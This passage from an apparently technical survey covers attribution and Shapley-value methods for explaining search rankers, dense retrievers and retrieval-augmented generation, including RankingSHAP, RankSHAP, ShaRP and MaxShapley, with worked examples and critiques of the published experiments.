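Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, observe that the 2019 study never tested how faithful each method was. They did so for two retrievers, DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2, on 200 queries with five passages each. Their test masks a passage's words one at a time, once from the most important down and once from the least important up, and measures the gap between the two resulting curves. A random explanation scores about 0, and higher is better. They began with the choice of reference for integrated gradients:

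| Replacement for each ordinary token | DRAGON | Arctic Embed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Mask token | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Padding token | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.50 | 0.73 |

This time one reference was best for both models. Randl and colleagues offer the intuition that padding marks the empty space beyond a text, while an unknown word prompts the model to infer a meaning. As in other masking tests, the ranking also depends on what the test substitutes for a masked word.

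With the unknown-word reference, integrated gradients scored 0.50 and 0.73 on the two retrievers, compared with 0.49 and 0.69 for LIME and 0.48 and 0.69 for KernelSHAP. LIME and KernelSHAP had to group neighbouring tokens in passages of more than 63 tokens, which may explain their lower scores on Arctic Embed 2. Plain gradients did far worse, at 0.21 and −0.18. On these retrievers, LIME and KernelSHAP were about equally faithful, and the choice of reference mattered more than which of the two was used.

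Work on EXS with newer rankers has mostly raised doubts about its stability. Saha, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) used EXS in *ir_explain*, a software library that also includes LIRME, to explain why a transformer ranked a passage first for the query "what is the daily life of thai people". After they made a few trivial edits, such as changing "several persons" to "multiple persons", only three of the ten words in the explanation stayed the same, and one of those, "important", went from counting for the passage to counting against it.

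Agarwal's thesis appears to describe the same passage and edits, but it reports "life" as the strongest positive word both before and after the edits. "Life" is not among the three shared words in *ir_explain*, so the explanation seems to have changed between runs as well as between versions of the text. The thesis code draws only 100 altered copies, compared with 2,000 in the original EXS and 5,000 in the DeepSHAP study, and this small sample could account for much of the instability.

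Agarwal also compared EXS with occlusion on ten queries and the top five documents for each. The two methods' orderings of the ten words that EXS rated highest had an average rank correlation of only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For one query, the correlation was 0.69 on one document and −0.16 on another.

The methods disagreed even on the sign of the attribution for "sanuk", a Thai word for fun and the subject of the passage. EXS and occlusion gave it a negative attribution, while LIRME rated it the most important word in the passage's favour. The ranker splits the word into two fragments, "san" and "uk", so it may not recognise the term. Agarwal suggests this as a reason for the low ratings from EXS and occlusion, but does not explain LIRME's high one.

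## How can the order of a whole result list be attributed?

The explanations of rankers described so far mostly account for one document's score at a time, and averaging them over a list can point to the wrong features. Suppose a ranker adds up three features of each document:

| Document | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
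| C | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |

Because this ranker only adds, each entry is also the feature's Shapley value for that document's score, with a reference of zeros. Feature 3 receives more credit than the other two features together in all three documents. But it raises every score by the same amount, so the order would be ABC without it too. (A background sample drawn from these three documents would fix the problem here, since they all have the same value, but people usually draw the background from a whole collection.)

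A feature with little weight in the score can decide the order. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a college that scores applicants by 0.4 times their school grades, 0.4 times their test result and 0.2 times their essay. Ranking by the essay alone gives the same top four in the same order. Grades and test results add up to 9 for each of the six best applicants, so only the essay separates them.

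### Masking a feature in every document at once

To attribute the order of a whole result list, one can change the value function so that it scores the order. For each coalition of features, one masks all the other features in every document, runs the ranker on the altered documents and sorts them again. The coalition's value is a number computed from the new order, such as its similarity to the original order. Shapley's formula then applies as usual.

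Masking a feature gives it the same replacement value in every document, so the model can no longer use that feature to distinguish them. For text, the players are usually words, and masking a word removes it from every document in the list.

*Kendall's tau* measures the similarity of two orders by counting pairs. If two orders of $n$ documents agree on which document comes first in $C$ pairs and disagree in $D$ pairs, then

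$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Every pair counts equally, so swapping the last two documents lowers it as much as swapping the first two.

*Normalised discounted cumulative gain*, or NDCG, gives more weight to the top of the list. Each document has a *gain*, which says how relevant it is, and a discount reduces the gain further down the list:

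$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{r=1}^{n} \frac{\text{gain}_r}{\log_2(r+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}$$

The discounts for the first three places are 1, 1.585 and 2. If A, B and C have gains of 3, 1 and 0, the order ABC has a DCG of 3 + 0.631 + 0 = 3.631. This is the best possible order, so its NDCG is 1.

Feature 3 never changes the order and therefore receives zero, which leaves four coalitions of the other two:

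| Features kept | Order | Kendall's tau with ABC | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | ABC | 1 | 1 |
| 1 only | ACB | 1/3 | 0.964 |
| 2 only | BAC | 1/3 | 0.797 |
| Neither | CBA | −1 | 0.587 |

With Kendall's tau, feature 1 adds 4/3 if it comes first and 2/3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1. The same calculation gives feature 2 a value of 1. With NDCG, the values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.964 - 0.587) + (1 - 0.797)\right] \approx 0.290,$$
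$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.797 - 0.587) + (1 - 0.964)\right] \approx 0.123.$$

Each feature alone puts one pair of documents in the wrong order. Feature 1 correctly puts A first but swaps B and C, which barely lowers NDCG. Feature 2 lowers it more because it puts the wrong document first.

The gains also determine what NDCG explains. Here they agree with the ranker's own order, so the values show what produced that order. If the gains instead come from people who rate C best and A worst, with gains of 3 for C, 1 for B and 0 for A, the two features receive about −0.221 and −0.192. These values measure how much each feature helps the ranker satisfy people, not why the ranker produced this order.

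### Documents that tie

With neither feature kept, A, B and C all have the same score. The order CBA in the last row comes from the software's tie-breaking rule, so the attributions depend on that rule. If tied pairs counted as neither agreement nor disagreement, tau would be 0 in that row instead of −1, and each feature would receive 1/2 instead of 1.

*The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues, 2026) gives a worse case. A table has two columns and four rows, (20, 26), (30, 13), (40, 0) and (0, 39). Ranking by the sum of the columns, highest first, puts the rows in order 1, 2, 3, 4. Ranking by either column alone reverses three of the six pairs. The paper breaks ties by row number, so ignoring both columns also gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Each column therefore changes the number of reversed pairs by +3 if it is added first and by −3 if it is added second.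 Its Shapley value is 0, although the order depends on both columns. Breaking ties at random and averaging the results would instead credit each column with 1.5 correctly ordered pairs.

Search software often stores candidates in the order an earlier stage retrieved them. If it also keeps tied documents in that order, the empty coalition may already have a high tau, leaving little to divide among the features.

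### Rank-LIME

*Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) adapts LIME and was among the first methods to produce attributions for an entire ranked list. It counts how often each word occurs in the query and in each document, then changes these counts for one word or a group of words at a time. The changes follow word correlations in 1,000 training documents, so words that usually occur together tend to change together. The ranker orders each altered list, and lists closer to the original get more weight. The distance from the original is the sum of the cosine distances between the original and altered versions of the query and of every document.

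The last step is to fit a linear model, which scores a document by multiplying each word's count by its weight and adding the results. Ordinary LIME would minimise the squared error of the scores, but Rank-LIME is designed to work when only the order is available. Kendall's tau and NDCG are unsuitable for fitting because they jump whenever two documents swap places and stay constant between swaps. Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan tried four smooth substitutes, including ApproxNDCG and NeuralNDCG, which both approximate NDCG.

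Rank-LIME was tested on 50 queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of web search queries and passages, using the top ten passages for each query and the eight words with the most weight. The main measure, *fidelity*, is Kendall's tau between the ranker's order and the order that the word weights produce. For a ranker based on the language model BERT, Rank-LIME scored 0.47. Combining EXS explanations of every pair of documents scored 0.42, averaging EXS explanations of single documents scored 0.39, and random weights scored 0.19. A tau of 0.47 means that about 33 of the 45 pairs of passages are in the same order as the ranker put them, compared with about 27 for random weights.

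The settings made as much difference as the method. In a separate comparison on the BERT ranker, fidelity ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. ApproxNDCG with groups of words scored highest and took about 500 seconds per explanation. NeuralNDCG with one word at a time scored 0.41.

### RankingSHAP

*RankingSHAP* (Heuss et al., 2025) uses the listwise masking described above. For each coalition, it takes one example from the background data, copies its values for the masked features into every document, ranks the documents again and computes Kendall's tau between the new order and the original. It passes tau to KernelSHAP as if it were a model's output, so the existing SHAP library can estimate the Shapley values. The user can replace tau with a measure that covers only the top of the list, the position of one document, or the positions of one group relative to another.

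Heuss and colleagues demonstrate the method on an artificial model that ranks job candidates. The model adds up a candidate's skills, experience and grades, after rescaling the grades to allow for each university's grading system. It multiplies the total by 0.1 if the candidate does not meet the job's requirements, unless they graduated from one favoured university. It also multiplies the total by 0.7 for graduates of another university.

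In one list, all three candidates meet the requirements and score 2.37, 2.18 and 1.67. If none met them, the scores would drop to 0.24, 0.22 and 0.17, but the order would be the same. RankingSHAP correctly gives the feature for meeting the requirements a value of about zero. Computing ordinary SHAP values for each candidate's score and then combining them gives this feature the highest importance, because meeting the requirements keeps each score high.

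In another list, a candidate from the disadvantaged university has the highest total of the four, 2.27, but the penalty cuts it to 1.59 and puts the candidate third. RankingSHAP gives the university a larger value here than in a list without such a candidate, which could alert an auditor to the bias. Neither ordinary SHAP nor a method that selects the two most useful features shows this increase. But all three methods detect when an unqualified graduate of the favoured university tops a list.

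The example shows what listwise values are for, but it is a small test. The lists have three or four candidates, and Heuss and colleagues compared the results with rough expectations they derived from the model's rules. They also advise comparing values across lists. A low value for the job requirements means little until one knows that it is high for most other lists.

### A test against RankingSHAP's own target

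The paper's preprint also reports tests on two standard ranking datasets. MQ2008 has 800 queries and 46 features per query-document pair, and MSLR-10k has 10,000 queries and 136 features. The ranker was an ensemble of boosted trees, not a neural network. Heuss and colleagues used a longer estimate of the same Shapley values that RankingSHAP estimates, based on 65,536 samples, as the correct answer. The table shows by how many places, on average, each method misplaced the features that this estimate ranked highest.

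| Method | MQ2008, top 3 | MQ2008, top 10 | MSLR-10k, top 3 | MSLR-10k, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankingSHAP | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Rank-LIME, reimplemented | 1.2 | 6.2 | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| SHAP, average of five documents | 2.7 | 5.8 | 24.1 | 27.1 |
| LIME, average of five documents | 10.9 | 13.9 | 13.4 | 16.6 |
| Random | 21.1 | 18.6 | 66.9 | 62.9 |

RankingSHAP was almost certain to have the smallest errors, because it was the only method in the table that estimates these values. Its small errors on the leading features show that the usual number of samples is enough to find them, but its errors on minor features were much larger. Across all 136 features of MSLR-10k, it misplaced a feature by 26 places on average, compared with 45 for random values.

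The result for ordinary SHAP is more informative because it shows how far averaged explanations of scores can be from an explanation of the order. On MSLR-10k, the averaged explanations misplaced the three most important features by 24 places. The Rank-LIME row is little evidence about Rank-LIME as published, which uses correlated changes and a ranking loss. Heuss and colleagues instead changed each feature of each document independently, fitted the results with ordinary LIME and averaged the coefficients over the documents.

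(The version published in 2025 has a revised evaluation, which measures how correct and how complete an explanation is.)

Listwise explanations take more computation than pointwise ones because each mask requires a new score for every document. With 46 features, the SHAP library uses 2,140 masks by default. A list of ten documents with 100 background examples therefore requires 2.14 million scores, which is feasible for trees but slow for a transformer. Even with a single background example, a transformer would have to run 21,400 times.

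Standke and colleagues studied when Shapley values can be computed exactly, without sampling, for simple rankers that sort the rows of a table by a sum, a maximum or a minimum, or column by column as in a dictionary. If the measure is the number of reversed pairs, exact values can be computed in polynomial time for all of these rankers, provided that the numbers in a sum are small integers. If the measure is the furthest distance that any row moves, exact computation is as hard as the counting problems that make exact SHAP values infeasible for neural networks. Sampling can still keep the absolute error small in every case they consider.

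### RankSHAP

In *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2025) use the same general approach but value a coalition by NDCG or another measure of ranking quality from a family they define. They restate the Shapley axioms for rankings and prove that, once the measure is fixed, only the Shapley value satisfies them. For long inputs, they estimate the Shapley value with a form of KernelSHAP.

The tests cover neural rankers based on BERT, T5 and Llama 2. For the BERT ranker and the top ten passages from MS MARCO, RankSHAP's fidelity was 0.59, compared with 0.45 for RankingSHAP and 0.41 for Rank-LIME. This means RankSHAP put about 36 of the 45 pairs of passages in the right order, while RankingSHAP put about 33 and Rank-LIME about 32.

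Part of RankSHAP's lead over Rank-LIME comes from the settings used for Rank-LIME. Chowdhury, Zick and Allan ran Rank-LIME with NeuralNDCG and one word at a time. Those settings also scored 0.41 in the original Rank-LIME paper, but the best settings there scored 0.49. If the two experiments are comparable, using the best settings would reduce RankSHAP's lead from 0.18 to 0.10.

Fidelity is also an odd test for listwise Shapley values. It scores each document by multiplying each word's attribution by the word's count and adding up the results, so it treats a positive attribution as a reason to move a document up. Rank-LIME's weights have that meaning, but a listwise Shapley value is positive if the word helps to produce the order, whether it moves documents up or down. Suppose a ranker only penalises a spam word, which occurs zero times in A, once in B and twice in C. The order is ABC, entirely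 because of the spam word. If tied documents count as a tau of 0, the word's listwise value is 1. Multiplying the counts by 1 gives scores of 0, 1 and 2, so the reconstructed order is CBA and the fidelity is −1, even though the Shapley value is exact.

RankSHAP's high fidelity therefore suggests that the words that matter to these rankers mostly help a document rank higher, as query words usually do. It doesn't show that RankSHAP's values are closer than RankingSHAP's to the quantity that either method is designed to measure.

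Chowdhury, Zick and Allan also tested whether the explanations agree with human intuition, in a study with 30 people. RankSHAP scored 0.56, and the methods they compared it with scored 0.52 and 0.47. With so few people, a lead of 0.04 is weak evidence that RankSHAP agrees with intuition better.

### Why one item is where it is

ShaRP explains the rank of one item rather than the order of the whole list, which is enough for someone like a rejected applicant. It masks features only in that item. To value a coalition, it keeps the item's values for the features in the coalition and fills in the rest from other items in the dataset. It then ranks the altered item against its unaltered competitors and averages the result over many replacements. Because a lower rank number is better, ShaRP reverses the sign. It can also explain the item's score or whether the item reaches the top $k$.

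The next table applies several value functions to documents A, B and C. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rows for single documents use zeros as replacements and leave feature 3 in place. (With ShaRP's usual replacements, feature 3 would receive nothing, because it has the same value in every document.)

| What the values explain | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole order, by Kendall's tau | 1 | 1 |
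| Whole order, by NDCG | 0.290 | 0.123 |
| Rank of A | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Rank of B | 0 | 1 |
| Rank of C | 0 | 0 |
| A's lead over B in score | 4 | −1 |

Without features 1 and 2, A would be third, so the two features share a gain of two places. C is last no matter which of its features are kept, so neither feature gets credit or blame. The last row uses B as the reference for A, as ShaRP does to explain why one item beats another. A leads B by 3 points because of feature 1 and despite feature 2. A listwise value cannot show this because it gives each feature a single number for the whole list.

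Explaining a score and explaining a rank can lead to different conclusions on real data. Pliatsika and colleagues examined a ranking of 189 American computer science departments by their publications in four areas. Interdisciplinary work mattered most for Texas A&M's score, and theory lowered the score. Systems research mattered most for its rank, and theory helped slightly. This can happen if a few departments publish so much theory that they raise the average, because a department can then be below average but still ahead of most others. Further down the ranking, many departments have nearly the same score, so contributions to the score are all small and similar, while contributions to the rank remain distinct.

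*CQD-SHAP* (Abbasi and Heindorf, 2025) uses ShaRP's value function to explain answers to queries over a *knowledge graph*, a database of facts that is usually incomplete. The players are the parts of the query. A neural network that guesses missing facts handles the parts in the coalition, and a plain lookup handles the others. In one example, a user asks for drugs that are prescribed for diabetes and damage the kidneys, and insulin ranks high. The first part of the query contributes 10 places to insulin's rank and the second contributes 450, so the user knows to check the supposed link between insulin and kidney damage.

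### The dispute over axioms

Chowdhury, Zick and Allan say that RankingSHAP violates all four of their axioms, which are versions of efficiency, symmetry, null player and monotonicity (a condition much like consistency), but Heuss and colleagues say that it inherits the axioms from SHAP. Both papers concern the same algorithm, so at most one of them can be right on this point.

The disagreement comes from the loss that each side thinks RankingSHAP minimises. Chowdhury, in *Interpreting Ranking Models*, the slides for the RankSHAP paper, gives it as

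$$\sum_{z} \left[\tau\big(f(z),\, g(z)\big)\right]^2 \pi(z),$$

where $f(z)$ is the ranker's order under mask $z$, $g(z)$ is an order that the explanation produces, and $\pi(z)$ is the mask's weight. An explanation fitted in this way would have no particular reason to satisfy the axioms. The formula is also strange on its face. If $\tau$ is the usual correlation, the loss is lowest when the two orders are unrelated. It makes sense only if $\tau$ stands for a distance, and it then resembles Rank-LIME's approach of imitating the ranker's order.

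The published algorithm does something else. It compares the ranker's order under each mask with the ranker's *original* order, written $f(x)$ here, and gives the resulting number to KernelSHAP, which minimises

$$\sum_{z} \left[\tau\big(f(x),\, f(z)\big) - \Big(\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)\right]^2 \pi(z).$$

This method uses KernelSHAP's ordinary regression with tau as the value function. Solving the regression over all masks gives the exact Shapley value. The resulting explanation does not itself produce an order.

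Shapley's theorem applies to any value function, so the formula satisfies the axioms whether a coalition's value is tau, NDCG, one item's rank or a bank's profit. The worked example confirms this for tau. The Shapley values of 1 and 1 add up to the total change from −1 to 1, the two features that contribute equally receive equal shares, and feature 3 receives nothing. Monotonicity holds because the formula averages what a feature adds to each coalition, using weights that are never negative. Heuss and colleagues are therefore right about exact values, while a sampled estimate satisfies the axioms approximately.

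The slides give RankSHAP's loss as the squared difference between $\text{NDCG}(f(z))$ and $\text{NDCG}(g(z))$. If $g(z)$ is an order that the explanation produces, its NDCG is not a linear function of the attributions, so the theorem behind KernelSHAP does not apply. This problem does not affect the exact formula on the same slide.

Attributions based on tau and NDCG both satisfy the efficiency axiom, which requires them to add up to the difference between the full order's score and the score with everything masked. The original order has a tau of 1 with itself and the fully masked order has a tau of −1, so the tau attributions add up to 2. The full order has an NDCG of 1 and the fully masked order has an NDCG of 0.587, so the NDCG attributions add up to 0.413.

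Additivity has less practical meaning for rankings than for scores, because the explanations of two rankers' orders do not add up to an explanation of the order produced by their combined scores. For example, if one ranker uses only feature 1 and another uses only feature 2, and each is explained separately by tau with the same tie-break as before, each ranker's feature receives 4/3. When a single ranker adds the two scores, each feature receives 1. The axiom holds for sums of value functions, but the tau of a combined ranker is not the sum of the two rankers' taus.

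Later papers disagree about whether RankingSHAP satisfies the Shapley axioms, without examining the two losses. Abbasi and Heindorf write that it fails efficiency and monotonicity, "as correctly demonstrated" in the RankSHAP paper, but offer no argument of their own. Standke and colleagues treat RankingSHAP's masking of columns as an ordinary Shapley game, with the number of reversed pairs as its measure, so the axioms would have to hold.

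The misreading may also affect the experiments. If Chowdhury, Zick and Allan ran RankingSHAP with the loss on the slides, the fidelity of 0.45 measures a different method. Neither Standke and colleagues nor Abbasi and Heindorf repeat the comparison. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same neural ranker with the same masks and check each against exact values of its own target, which is possible for a list with about ten distinct features. The axioms do not settle the choice between tau and NDCG, which depends on whether the user cares about the entire list or mainly about the top.

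## How are the methods used on transformer retrievers and on answers generated from retrieved documents?

Transformer search models come in two main types. A *cross-encoder* takes the query and a document as one text and outputs a relevance score. Query words and document words can influence one another in every layer. The model has to run once for every query-document pair, so search engines mostly use it to re-rank a short list. A *dense retriever* turns the query and the document into separate vectors and scores the pair by the similarity of the vectors. A search engine can compute the document vectors in advance, which makes it practical to search millions of documents.

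### Cross-encoders

A cross-encoder reads the question and document together as one input and outputs one score, so attribution methods can treat it like any other ranker. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) uses Shapley-based attributions to explain a T5 cross-encoder that scores a retrieved document's relevance to a question from −1 to 1. Yalavarthi ran the SHAP library's partition explainer, which computes Owen values, on nine question–document pairs. When the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" was paired with Feilden's Wikipedia article, "Henry" received +0.150 and "occupation" +0.109. When the same question was paired with an article about mitochondria, "Henry" received −0.280.

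Yalavarthi concludes that the model mainly matches names and does not judge meaning. The examples fit that conclusion but cannot establish it, because the mitochondria article has both the wrong name and the wrong subject. Changing only the name in Feilden's article would show the effect of the name alone. Yalavarthi also calls for a larger sample.

Other studies look inside cross-encoders without using Shapley values. In *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2025) blocked attention between parts of the input to MonoBERT and measured the quality of its rankings by NDCG. The intact model scored 0.81 and a random order 0.48. Stopping document words from attending to one another lowered the score to 0.67. Stopping information from flowing from query to document lowered it to 0.79, and blocking the opposite direction lowered it to 0.80. Neither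 of these last two drops was statistically significant. Matching may still matter, because blocking one route at a time is a form of leave-one-out and can miss the importance of two routes that can substitute for each other.

*How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) combined ablations with integrated gradients for neurons and a method that estimates how little information a model needs to keep its output. Some attention heads in the early and middle layers match identical words in the query and document, while heads in the last layers match words with related meanings. Two versions of MonoBERT relied on signs of relevance, but the smaller MiniLM seemed to rely on signs of non-relevance, so findings about one cross-encoder may not hold for another.

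### Why a similarity score calls for pairs of words

In the simplest case, a dense retriever's score is the dot product $e(a)^\top e(b)$ of the vectors for a query $a$ and a document $b$. If a reference text has a vector of zeros, replacing either text with it makes the score zero. With the query and the document as the two players, the score therefore comes entirely from their interaction, and each has a Shapley value of half the score, whatever the texts are about.

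One can hold the query fixed and divide the score among the document's words, but this doesn't show which query words they match. Suppose an encoder simply adds up word vectors. The query is "cheap flights", with vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the document is "low fares", with vectors (1, 0) and (1, 2). The score of 6 is the sum of four dot products:

| | low | fares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 2 | 2 | 4 |
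| flights | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Attribution to single document words gives only the bottom row. The other rows show that "fares" matches both query words, while "low" matches only "cheap".

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, derive such a table for any differentiable encoder. (A Siamese encoder applies the same network to both texts.) They start from the interaction between the texts, with $r_a$ and $r_b$ as references:

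$$f(a,b) - f(a,r_b) - f(r_a,b) + f(r_a,r_b) = \left[e(a)-e(r_a)\right]^\top\left[e(b)-e(r_b)\right]$$

By the principle behind integrated gradients, $e(a) - e(r_a) = J_a(a - r_a)$. Here $J_a$ is the *integrated Jacobian*, which holds the rate at which each output entry changes with each input entry, averaged along the straight line from the reference to the input. Substituting this for both texts gives

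$$\sum_{i,j} (a-r_a)_i\,(J_a^\top J_b)_{ij}\,(b-r_b)_j.$$

Each term belongs to one entry of each input. Adding up the terms for the same two words gives their cell in the table.

The table adds up to the score only if the references have zero vectors. To ensure this, Möller and colleagues subtract the embedding of a text made only of padding tokens from every embedding. They also replace cosine similarity, which is undefined for a zero vector, with the dot product. The encoder then needs fine-tuning, and the best model's correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.859, compared with 0.876 without the changes. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a later version of the method produces approximate attributions for unmodified encoders.

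In one example, the adjusted model correctly matched "not ... good" with "bad". But a few strong pairs rarely account for the whole score. The top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues had to include 78% of the pairs to bring that deviation below 5 percentage points. Accuracy also depends on the layer. For their best model, 50 points along the line were enough to attribute the score to word representations in layer nine, while 2,500 were too few for the early layers. Layer-nine representations already mix each word with its context, so the value for a pair there reflects that context as well as the two words. These experiments tested sentence similarity, not search.

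Randl and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the query and the document separately, which scores individual words but not pairs of words. They conclude that dense retrievers still depend strongly on shared keywords. On PopQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia entities, 99% of query words were in the top half of the document's tokens by attribution for DRAGON. The figure was only 30% for Arctic Embed 2, which weakly supports the conclusion for that model.

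### Rewriting queries with attributions

Garouani and Mothe (2026), in *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting*, use attributions to rewrite search queries. They compute integrated gradients for each query word on the top five documents and average them. They then give these averages to a language model, Mistral 7B, and prompt it to rewrite the query by keeping the high-scoring words and clarifying the low-scoring ones. For "What is actually in chicken nuggets?", "nuggets" received 0.648, "chicken" 0.217 and every other word less than 0.02.

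The table gives NDCG for the top ten results. SPLADE represents texts by weights on vocabulary words, while TCT-ColBERT uses dense vectors.

| Retriever and collection | Original query | Rewritten without attributions | Rewritten with attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLADE, medicine | 0.335 | 0.298 | 0.364 |
| SPLADE, finance | 0.341 | 0.288 | 0.337 |
| SPLADE, science | 0.677 | 0.660 | 0.696 |
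| TCT-ColBERT, medicine | 0.390 | 0.339 | 0.394 |
| TCT-ColBERT, finance | 0.356 | 0.324 | 0.366 |
| TCT-ColBERT, science | 0.577 | 0.598 | 0.636 |

Rewriting queries with attributions beat rewriting them without attributions in every case, and beat the original query in five of six. The largest gain over the original, 10% in the last row, is doubtful. The published NDCG for those original queries is identical at every cutoff to their mean average precision, a different measure, which looks like a copying error. The comparison also lacks a version with shuffled attributions, which would show whether the attribution values themselves help or whether any list of words and weights would have the same effect on Mistral.

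Queries cut down to the words with above-average attributions did much worse than the original queries. A word with a low attribution adds little to the scores of the current top documents, but those may be the wrong documents.

### Features of the embedding

An alternative to word attributions is to break the vectors into features with a sparse autoencoder. If the features' directions were perpendicular, the dot product would be a sum over the features that the query and the document share. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains a score by listing shared features with short descriptions written by a language model. For a question about Marx's account of profit, one description was "Surplus value and capitalist profit".

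Some features are hard to find in the document's own vector, so *Xetrieval* also looks for shared features in the vectors of a summary, a statement of purpose, and questions and answers about the document. It trains small networks to predict these vectors. This adds features to the list, but a listed feature may be inactive in the vector that the retriever scored.

Cai and colleagues tested the lists of selected features by removing those features' directions from the original document vector. This lowered the similarity on all seven datasets, and by more on average than removing the same number of features chosen by a plain sparse autoencoder. The result supports the selected features as a set. Unlike Shapley values, the method doesn't divide the score among them.

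*ExpertLens* (Sokli, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) also labels directions in the embedding space, for retrievers that pass each text through several expert sub-networks. It maps how the experts organise a collection but does not explain individual scores.

### Retrieved documents as players

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a retriever finds documents and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from them. The documents can then be the players. There are several ways to give a set of documents a value, and they answer different questions:

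| Value of a set of documents | What a share describes | Work for $m$ documents |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's score for a new answer written from that set | Help in producing a good answer | Up to $2^m$ answers, each with its own judging |
| Probability of the original answer given that set | Influence on the answer the model wrote | Up to $2^m$ runs, with no new answers |
| Best support in that set for each point of the answer | Evidence for the answer | One support score per document and point |

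In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call attribution by influence *contributive* and attribution by support *corroborative*. If a model misreads a document and writes something false, the document influenced the answer but doesn't support it. A document can also support an answer it didn't influence, when the model answers from its training.

Cost is the main obstacle, as Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) note in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) computed exact Shapley values for summaries of eight Amazon reviews. Each query needed 255 summaries, each judged four times by a language model, for a total of 1,275 calls that cost about $1.30 with GPT-4o.

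Faster methods exist for long texts. In *TextGenSHAP*, Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues report document-level explanations within seconds. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses nearest-neighbour search to attribute single words of an answer, such as names and numbers.

### Two documents with the same fact

Suppose documents A and B both contain the fact that answers a question, and C is useless. As with two attention heads that do the same job, leave-one-out gives A and B zero, while Shapley values give them 1/2 each. Both methods give C zero. Ye and Yoganarasimhan use this example to argue for paying the documents' writers according to Shapley values.

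They also argue that the rule discourages redundant content because each copy receives less credit. But someone who posts several copies can still gain total credit. If a rival posts three copies of A and the retriever returns all four documents, each document receives 1/4 of the credit and the rival collects 3/4. To prevent this, a payment scheme would have to remove copies or treat them as one player before applying the formula.

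Their own method, *Cluster Shapley*, also treats similar documents as one player, but does so to save computation. It groups documents whose embeddings are close, computes exact values for the groups, and divides each group's value equally among its members, so the rival would still get 3/4. On 48 queries about 24 products, where the average Shapley value was 1.08, its mean absolute error with few subsets was about 0.2, compared with more than 0.4 for KernelSHAP and random orders.

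Ye and Yoganarasimhan report that splitting the credit equally gives an average error of 158%, while splitting it by relevance to the query gives 32%. The 158% mostly reflects documents with values near zero, where a small error is a huge percentage. The absolute errors were about the same, at 0.33 for the equal split and 0.34 for the relevance split.

### MaxShapley

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, avoid generating new answers by choosing a value function with an exact shortcut. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each document supports each point. The value of a set $I$ of documents is

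$$U(I) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in I} v_{ij},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is document $i$'s support for point $j$ and $w_j$ is the point's weight. Only the best support for each point counts. By additivity, one can find the Shapley values for each point separately and add them up.

For a single point, the method sorts the documents by support and divides each slice of support equally among the documents that reach it, as in the earlier max-pooling example. If A and B each have support of 0.9 and C has 0.3, the first 0.3 gives each document 0.1. The remaining 0.6 gives A and B 0.3 each. The values are therefore 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9.

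Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three datasets, with six documents per question. On MuSiQue, whose questions need facts from two documents, the overlap between MaxShapley's top documents and those that people had labelled relevant was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values with a judge. For similar quality, KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley, which is most of the number needed for the exact calculation.

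MaxShapley overlapped more with the human labels than the exact Shapley values did on two of the datasets, which is possible because the labels record relevance rather than Shapley values. The exact values are also noisy, since the judge gave two answers with the same meaning average scores of 0.3 and 1.0. The rank correlation between MaxShapley and the exact values was above 0.5 on two datasets and lower on MS MARCO.

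This value function is fast to compute, but it only lets documents compete to support a point, not support it jointly. Suppose one document names a film's director and another gives that director's birthplace. The point "the film's director was born in Lyon" follows only from the two together, so each may score poorly on its own. Splitting the answer into smaller points would help, but the result would then depend on how the language model splits it.

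### Leave-one-out and ContextCite

ContextCite adapts LIME to the generator's context, usually with sentences as the players. It fits a Lasso regression to the *logit* of the original answer's probability, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit. Unlike LIME, it gives all masks equal weight. In one example with Llama 3 8B, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because only two sentences had much effect.

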